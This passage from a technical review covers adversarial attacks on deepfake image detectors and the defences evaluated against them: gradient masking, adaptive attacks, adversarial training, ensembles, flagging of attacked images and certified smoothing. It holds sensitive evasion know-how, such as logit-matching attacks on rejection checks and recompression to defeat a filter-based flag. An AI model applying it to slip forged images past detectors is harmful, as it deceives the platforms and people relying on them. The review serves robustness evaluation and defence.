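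Rounding could also contribute. The detector has a single output and codes "real" as 1, so for the real images it is most confident about, a 32-bit score would round to exactly 1 and the gradient would become zero. That might explain why PGD left at least 70% of the real images untouched at every budget, but not why the share rose. An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by counting the images with a zero gradient, repeating the attack with the logit as the loss, and starting each larger-budget run from the perturbation found at the smaller budget.

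### Masking caused by the attacker

Attackers can also mask gradients by accident. Kim and colleagues did this by blurring their perturbations, and as a result none evaded SRM, the detector that filters for fine noise. When they replaced the blur with simulated JPEG compression, 83.4% evaded it.

The blur removes fine patterns, and the detector's filters remove smooth ones. For example, a blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a fine perturbation of +4, −4 and +4 on three neighbouring pixels into 0 at the middle pixel. A smooth perturbation of +4, +4 and +4 survives the blur, but a noise filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 turns it into −4 + 8 − 4 = 0. A pattern in between, such as +4, 0, −4 and 0 repeated across the image, gets through this blur at half strength, but a wider blur weakens it further. If $B$ is the blur, $H$ the filter and $L$ the loss, the gradient that reaches the perturbation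 is $B^{\top}H^{\top}\nabla L$, which is close to zero if the blur is wide enough.

If SRM's developers had run this attack, they could have reported a robust accuracy of 100% on fakes. Checking for missing gradients would have prevented this, and so would comparing SRM with other detectors, because the same blurred images evaded the frequency-based ones.

Even after the repair, SRM was the hardest of the 12 detectors to fool, and the next hardest let through 96.0% of the images. SRM may really be harder to fool at a budget of 2/255. But JPEG also removes fine detail, so the simulated compression may still have been hiding part of the gradient. A run without it would show how much. Kim and colleagues made both changes together, so the 83.4% doesn't measure the effect of removing the blur alone.

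### Two compressors, one of which masks

Räber and colleagues tested whether compressing and rebuilding an image before classification protects a classifier. They used general photographs and object categories, not deepfakes. For each defence, one attack ignored the compressor, one used its true gradient, and two used BPDA, with either the identity function or a small network trained to imitate the compressor. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 at 4/255 behind two neural compressors: Hyperprior, which aims to stay close to the original pixels, and CRDR, here set to produce realistic-looking detail.

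| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| PGD with the compressor's true gradient | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| BPDA with the imitation network | 1.0% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. The attack with full knowledge had no effect, while the attack that ignored the defence did considerable damage. Räber and colleagues also ran a 400-step attack with random noise in place of Hyperprior's gradient. Accuracy was 79.2% with the noise and 78.9% with the true gradient, so the gradient gave the attack no useful information. Raising the budget to 16/255 still left accuracy at 77.8%. Hyperprior would have looked like an excellent defence if tested only with white-box PGD, but attacking through the imitation network reduces accuracy to 1%.

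The order reverses with CRDR, where the true gradient gives the strongest attack in the table, as expected when a defence does not hide its gradients. Accuracy also falls as the budget grows, to 1.3% at 16/255 after 400 steps.

CRDR's 35.9% still overstates its robustness because it comes from only ten steps of PGD. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. An evaluator who checked only for gradient masking would have accepted the ten-step result, which is nearly twice the accuracy after 400 steps.

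Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstruction makes a compressor harder to attack and that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. They measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image. Its standard deviation was 0.33 for CRDR with little realism and 0.32 with a lot, so realism didn't make the gradients rougher. For the classifier without a compressor it was 0.05, however, which suggests that CRDR masks gradients to some extent at either setting. At 16/255, attacks using the imitation network's gradient sometimes beat those using the true gradient, which also suggests masking. The comparison between the two settings is therefore more reliable than either accuracy figure, and the 19.2% accuracy is best read as an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

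## Which defences hold up against an attacker who knows them?

Few developers of deepfake detectors have tested their defences against an attack designed to beat them. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI*, reviewed detectors of images, video, audio and text and found too little testing of adversarial robustness for all four. Without such an adaptive attack, a good result shows only that the defence stops the attacks its developers tried. Defences for ordinary image classifiers have been tested more thoroughly, and most of them failed.

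### Designing an adaptive attack

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already run adaptive attacks on their defences. Tramèr and colleagues still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, usually to that of a model with no defence, using existing techniques. A common mistake by developers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what the new defence required.

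They began by reading each paper and its code and guessing why the existing attacks had failed. One defence classified images with three networks, combined four scoring terms, drew random numbers and rejected unusual outputs. It looked hard to attack, but they compared the four terms and found that only one varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone cut accuracy to below 5%.

An evaluation should attack the whole system, including any preprocessing. Demchenko and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation of AEROBLADE, the detector that measures reconstruction error, used images attacked through a surrogate convolutional network. It therefore didn't test whether an attacker could change the reconstruction error itself, and their own attack showed that this is easy.

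Some systems also have a rejection step, which flags suspicious images for review. The attacker needs the detector to label the fake as real without flagging it. Suppose a system labels an image real if its logit is below 0, and flags it if a filter changes the logit by more than 3. The attacker could try to lower the sum of the logit and the amount by which the change exceeds 3, or lower whichever of the two is larger.

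| Altered fake | Logit as submitted | Logit after the filter | Excess over 3 | Sum | Larger of the two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −2 | +7 | −5 | +7 | Labelled real but flagged |
| B | −2 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −2 | Passes |

An attack that lowers the sum of the two values selects A, which fails. An attack that lowers the larger value selects B, because that value is below zero only if the fake passes both checks. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations had used inconsistent losses.

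One of their thirteen cases shows how much this matters. The defence had a separate, adversarially trained model for each class, which rejected images that did not seem to belong to it. The developers tested it with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes, although fooling the model for one of them was enough. Aiming at one wrong class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered it by only one more point, so some of the robustness was probably real.

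The case closest to the flagging methods now proposed for deepfakes is a defence that added random noise to an image and rejected it if the logits moved too much. The idea was that adversarial examples are fragile. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacked images at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, while minimum-distortion attacks leave images unusually close to the decision boundary, and that the test caught both oddities. So they picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to match its logits:

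$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|z(x+\delta) - z(x_t)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ gives the logits and $x_t$ is the ordinary image. The defence detected 17% of these attacks, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the objective over the noise, it detected none, and every image still fooled the classifier. The developers had tried averaging too, but with the ordinary PGD loss, which kept producing overconfident images.

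A standard attack package isn't enough to test whether a defence holds up against an attacker who knows it. Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack doesn't apply directly to defences that reject images. They also note that, of four defences tested by both them and AutoAttack's developers, AutoAttack only partly broke two that they broke completely. Their informal "no-free-lunch" rule is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes a method for rejecting adversarial images, concludes that a credible evaluation should attack the rejection step directly, check that perturbations stay within the limit and report how often the attack succeeds. Reporting the success rate matters because a method can seem to catch everything if the attacks were weak.

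### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its standard form, the developer attacks the current version of the detector throughout training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the weights $\theta$. The developer has to recompute the attack as the weights change, so training takes a lot of computation.

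Adversarial training has the best record on ordinary image classifiers. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) calls it one of the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attack, but describes its performance as poor. Tramèr and colleagues put the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on small photographs at over 40% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

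Adversarial training works less well when the attack used in training is weak. One of the thirteen defences deleted random pixels, rebuilt the image and added adversarial training. Its accuracy was 50% under its developers' attack and 32% under a stronger one. The 32% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the pixel deletion. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst cases.

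Serrano and colleagues ran the most detailed test on deepfake detectors. They tried eleven training strategies on their five face detectors and attacked 20% of the training images in each strategy. The strategies differed in which attacks they used and whether the attacks came from one architecture or several. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over PGD, FGSM and the frequency attack FPBA.

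| Attacked images used in training | C1: same model, familiar images | C3: different model, familiar images | C5: same model, unfamiliar images | C7: different model, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
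| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The fall from 85.7% to 1.1% suggests a nearly complete defence only against attacks transferred from the original detectors. Serrano and colleagues attribute it to "a total white box case", but they made the test images once, on the five original detectors, and showed the same images to every retrained one. After retraining, the C1 attacker therefore has the weights of a detector that the operator has replaced, and uses the same kinds of attack that the new detector saw in training.

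An attacker with the new weights could also submit the old images, so 1.1% is a lower limit on white-box success. Finding the true figure would require running PGD on the retrained detectors, with more steps than the four Serrano and colleagues used. They chose four because that was enough to reach the edge of the 9/255 budget, but reaching the edge does not guarantee finding the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

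Most of the retrained detectors did poorly even on old images if those images came from an attack they had not been trained on. The five detectors trained on FGSM images misclassified at most 1.4% of FGSM images, but four of them misclassified between 51.8% and 72.0% of PGD images. The fifth, the noise-filtering detector SRM, misclassified 7.9%.

On faces from the unfamiliar dataset, training on all three attacks left the detectors more vulnerable than no adversarial training. Only the two strategies based on FPBA alone lowered attack success in both C5 and C7, by 3.5 to 6.9 points. When Serrano and colleagues trained on two attacks and tested on the third, attack success on unfamiliar faces was higher than without adversarial training in all six comparisons, by up to 19 points for FPBA. They suspect the detectors overfitted to the particular traces of the training attacks. An operator who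 adopts adversarial training should therefore test it against other attacks and on other people's faces before relying on it.

### Ensembles that split the frequencies

An ensemble combines several detectors in the hope that an attacker can't fool them all at once. This often fails because detectors trained on the same task tend to rely on the same fragile features. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this overlap in *D4* by giving each network different information.

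D4 converts the image into its frequency components and divides them among four ResNet-50 networks. It ranks the frequencies by how much an attack exploits them and assigns them to the networks in turn, so that no network gets most of the ones most open to attack. Each network is adversarially trained, and the four vote. The scheme works because the traces in generated images are spread across the whole spectrum. A simple classifier could detect fakes well from about 6% of the frequency components, but not from a random 6% of the pixels.

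To fool all four networks, an attacker has to change four separate sets of frequencies. If fooling any one takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1, fooling all four takes $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Hooda and colleagues prove a related result about the number of perpendicular directions that lead to a successful attack. If the $n$ networks are about equally robust and a single "fake" vote is enough to flag the image, this number is roughly

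$$k \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\|g\|_2^2}{n\,\gamma^2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of one network's loss and $\gamma$ is the rise in loss needed to fool it. With four networks, an attacker who had 40 such directions against one network would have 10 against the ensemble. An attacker who searches by trial and error would find these harder to hit. An attacker who has the gradients needs only one, so the result says little about white-box attacks unless $k$ falls below 1.

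Hooda and colleagues tested D4 with six query attacks that use only the detector's output labels. Each attack had 50,000 queries per image, which they priced at $50 to $75 on a commercial service. The ℓ2 budget was 10, or about 6.6 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. The table gives the share of 100 generated bedroom pictures that passed as real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against TPR.

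| Detector | Average precision, no attack | SurFree | HSJA | QEBA | Triangle | Boundary | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet, three networks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| ARDD-AT, three networks with adversarial training | 100% | 91% | 23% | 97% | 18% | 19% | 43% |
| One frequency network with adversarial training | 98% | 93% | 11% | 53% | 51% | 6% | 10% |
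| D4, four networks | 93% | 28% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |

Boundary succeeded 6% of the time against the single adversarially trained network and SurFree succeeded 93% of the time, so a developer who tried only Boundary would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. The highest success rate of any single attack against D4 was 28%, far below the 93% to 100% for the other three. But an attacker who ran all six attacks on each picture would succeed on between 28% and 49% of them, depending on how much the successes overlap. With 100 pictures, the 28% is itself uncertain by about nine points in each direction.

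D4's robustness comes with some loss of accuracy. Average precision fell from 98% to 93% on the bedrooms, and from 98% to 78% on faces made by one diffusion model. All six attacks had a 0% success rate against D4 on images from another diffusion model, PNDM. However, a detector that flags nearly everything would also defeat these attacks. Neither average precision nor attack success rate measures how many real images the voting rule flags, so the false positive rate is needed too.

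Hooda and colleagues describe another of their tests as adaptive. It removes the peaks that generators leave in an image's frequency spectrum, and it lowered D4's average precision only from 93% to 92%. The edit targets frequency-based detectors in general rather than D4's weights or the way it divides the spectrum, so it isn't an adaptive attack in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. The larger gap is white-box defence, which Hooda and colleagues leave to future work.

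Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on three other ensembles, all built to classify small photographs, give reason for caution. One had trained its members to disagree, and its developers reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size lowered that to 26%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeated runs of a different kind of attack lowered it to 0%. Another took a majority vote of three networks that stored numbers at different precisions. Attacking the average of their outputs with 100 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. D4's networks are all differentiable, so the same simple attack is the obvious first test for it.

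### Flagging attacked images

A system can try to detect an attack instead of resisting it. Kim and colleagues tried three methods of doing this after the ImageCLEF competition, and two failed on ordinary images, even without an attacker adapting to them.

The first method cropped each image in three ways, recorded how eight detectors' scores changed and gave the 24 changes to a classifier. It separated attacked images from clean fakes with an AUC of 0.981. But JPEG compression of a real photograph changed the scores in almost the same way. On the competition's test images, the method flagged 87.2% of real images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50. Even at a quality of 90 or more it flagged 6.7%, too many for a platform where attacks are rare.

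They next measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of typical real and fake images. This method achieved a perfect AUC of 1.000 in a pilot with 100 images per category, but it flagged none of the 24,404 images in the full test set, including the 1,002 faces that Kim and colleagues had themselves attacked. Typical distances were 6.75 times larger in the full set than in the pilot, which made the threshold useless.

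The method that worked best applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it. If $T$ is the filter and $f$ the detector's logit, the signal is

$$\big|f(T(x)) - f(x)\big|.$$

The filter removes much of a fine perturbation, so it should move an attacked fake's logit sharply back towards its original value but barely change the logit of an untouched image. In a pilot with a simple classifier on top of CLIP, filtering moved the logits of attacked images by 31 on average and those of real images by 0.85. The shift has to be measured directly on the logits. Converting the scores to probabilities and back reduced the 31 to 0.30, because rounding erased the difference between very confident scores.

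Kim and colleagues compared six detectors built on the same CLIP network. Only one, Effort, gave a strong signal on every kind of fake.

| Attacked images | Effort, uncompressed | Effort, after JPEG at quality 80 | Range of the other five, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.41 to 0.91 |
| Other generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.77 |
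| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.55 to 0.78 |

For face swaps, the AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones fell to 0.47 at JPEG quality 70, no better than guessing. None of the filter combinations tested recovered a usable signal at that quality or below. Compression also removes fine detail, leaving little for the filter to undo.

The 0.98 is probably too optimistic. Effort was one of the 12 detectors that Kim and colleagues attacked to make those images, so the perturbation pushed Effort's own logit down and the filter let it recover. For the other three groups, they attacked different detectors. They expect results in practice to be closer to 0.81–0.89.

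They did not attack the flag itself, and they acknowledge that a perturbation designed around Effort could plausibly evade both the detector and the flag. The noise test that Tramèr and colleagues broke is nearly the same, but uses noise instead of a filter. An adaptive test would use an attack that lowers the logits of both the submitted image and its filtered copy, so that the two agree. A forger may not need such an attack, because saving the file at quality 70 would defeat the flag if the fake still passed as real afterwards. Kim and colleagues had already simulated compression in their attack so that it would survive.

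### What a certificate guarantees

All the results so far depend on the attacks that someone tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a given size can change the label, whatever the attacker knows. The leading method for large networks is randomised smoothing. As *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes it, the system adds random noise to many copies of the image, lets the network $F$ label each copy, and returns the most common label:

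$$G(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big[F(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A small change to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight version of this guarantee, which holds for any network. With two labels, if a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets the winning label, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

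$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the system estimates a lower limit from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

For a detector, the guarantee covers only small changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32, or about a fifth of a brightness step per colour value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of 12.2. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, a certificate with 99.9% confidence would reach only about $3.8\sigma$. Covering the attack would therefore require $\sigma = 3.2$ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, enough noise to hide the picture completely. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) deals with this difficulty,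 which grows with the number of pixels.

The problem is worse for deepfake detection because the evidence is so faint. Hooda and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 2, presumably on a 0–255 brightness scale, to D4's test images, and average precision fell from 93% to 78%. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ uses noise about 32 times as strong. A developer could train the detector on noisy images or remove the noise first, but denoising may also remove the generator's traces. There seems to be no published smoothing certificate for a deepfake detector, perhaps because the noise would reduce accuracy too much.

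*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) proves that a detector's AUC can't exceed a certain bound if its verdict rarely changes when noise blurs its internal representation of an image. The noise makes the representations of real and fake images overlap, and a detector that must give the same verdict despite the noise can't separate the images that overlap. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy gets worse as generators improve.

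A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover rescaling, recompression, a new hairstyle or a different fake. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the Shadow Attack, which exploits these limits by making changes that are hard to see but larger than the certified size. The system then issues a "spoofed" certificate for the wrong label, which would leave an operator who treated it as proof of authenticity worse off than one who had no certificate.

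*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* uses "certify" in a looser sense, without a proof. Its system works like that of Hashmi and colleagues, with a stricter threshold for use under attack. Its developers calibrated that threshold against adaptive attackers with limited computing power and a perturbation budget of 8/255, which few developers of deepfake defences have done. When at most 1% of generated images may pass as authentic, most ordinary detectors recognised almost no real images, even though some were up to 93% accurate.

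### Keeping a claim within its tests

A developer who hasn't run an adaptive attack can still make a useful claim by stating its limits. Wang and colleagues do this in *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, writing, "We do not consider white-box attacks or fully adaptive attacks". Their detector uses relations between fine and large-scale textures, and they tested it against transfer attacks, ordinary image damage and attacks that rebuild the fake with another generative model.

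Within those limits, the detector did well. Rebuilding the fakes lowered its accuracy from 99.6% to 95.2%, and lowered that of AIDE, the most accurate existing detector before the attack, from 87.3% to 49.9%. On RAID, the new detector was 94.1% accurate without an attack, and 88.1%, 78.4% and 81.6% accurate at perturbation sizes of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

The RAID figures are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. They are accuracies on equal numbers of attacked and real images, although the abstract calls the first a detection rate. At 16/255, the detector could have recognised every real image and caught only 57% of the fakes. Accuracy rose at the largest budget, 32/255, so those images can't be the worst case for this detector. The detector's two backbones, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, are not among RAID's surrogates, which may explain much of its resistance.

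The table applies the same limits to the other defences.

| Defence | Attacks tried | Adaptive? | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Serrano and colleagues | PGD, FGSM and FPBA images made on the original detectors | No | Resists familiar attacks carried over from its predecessor, on familiar kinds of fake |
| Split-frequency ensemble, Hooda and colleagues | Six label-only query attacks and a general frequency edit | No | Makes query attacks much harder at an ℓ2 budget of 10; white-box robustness unknown |
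| Median-filter flag, Kim and colleagues | PGD, FGSM and a similar multi-step attack, none aimed at the flag | No | Can flag lightly compressed images from attackers unaware of it |
| Texture relations, Wang and colleagues | RAID images and reconstruction | No, and the paper excludes it | Resists the transfer attacks and reconstructions tested |
| Calibrated authentication, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* | Perturbations up to 8/255 | Yes, with limited computing power | Wrongly certifies at most 1% of fakes from attackers of that strength |
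| Randomised smoothing | None needed within the certified size | Covered by the proof | The label can't change within a small ℓ2 distance, but it may be wrong |
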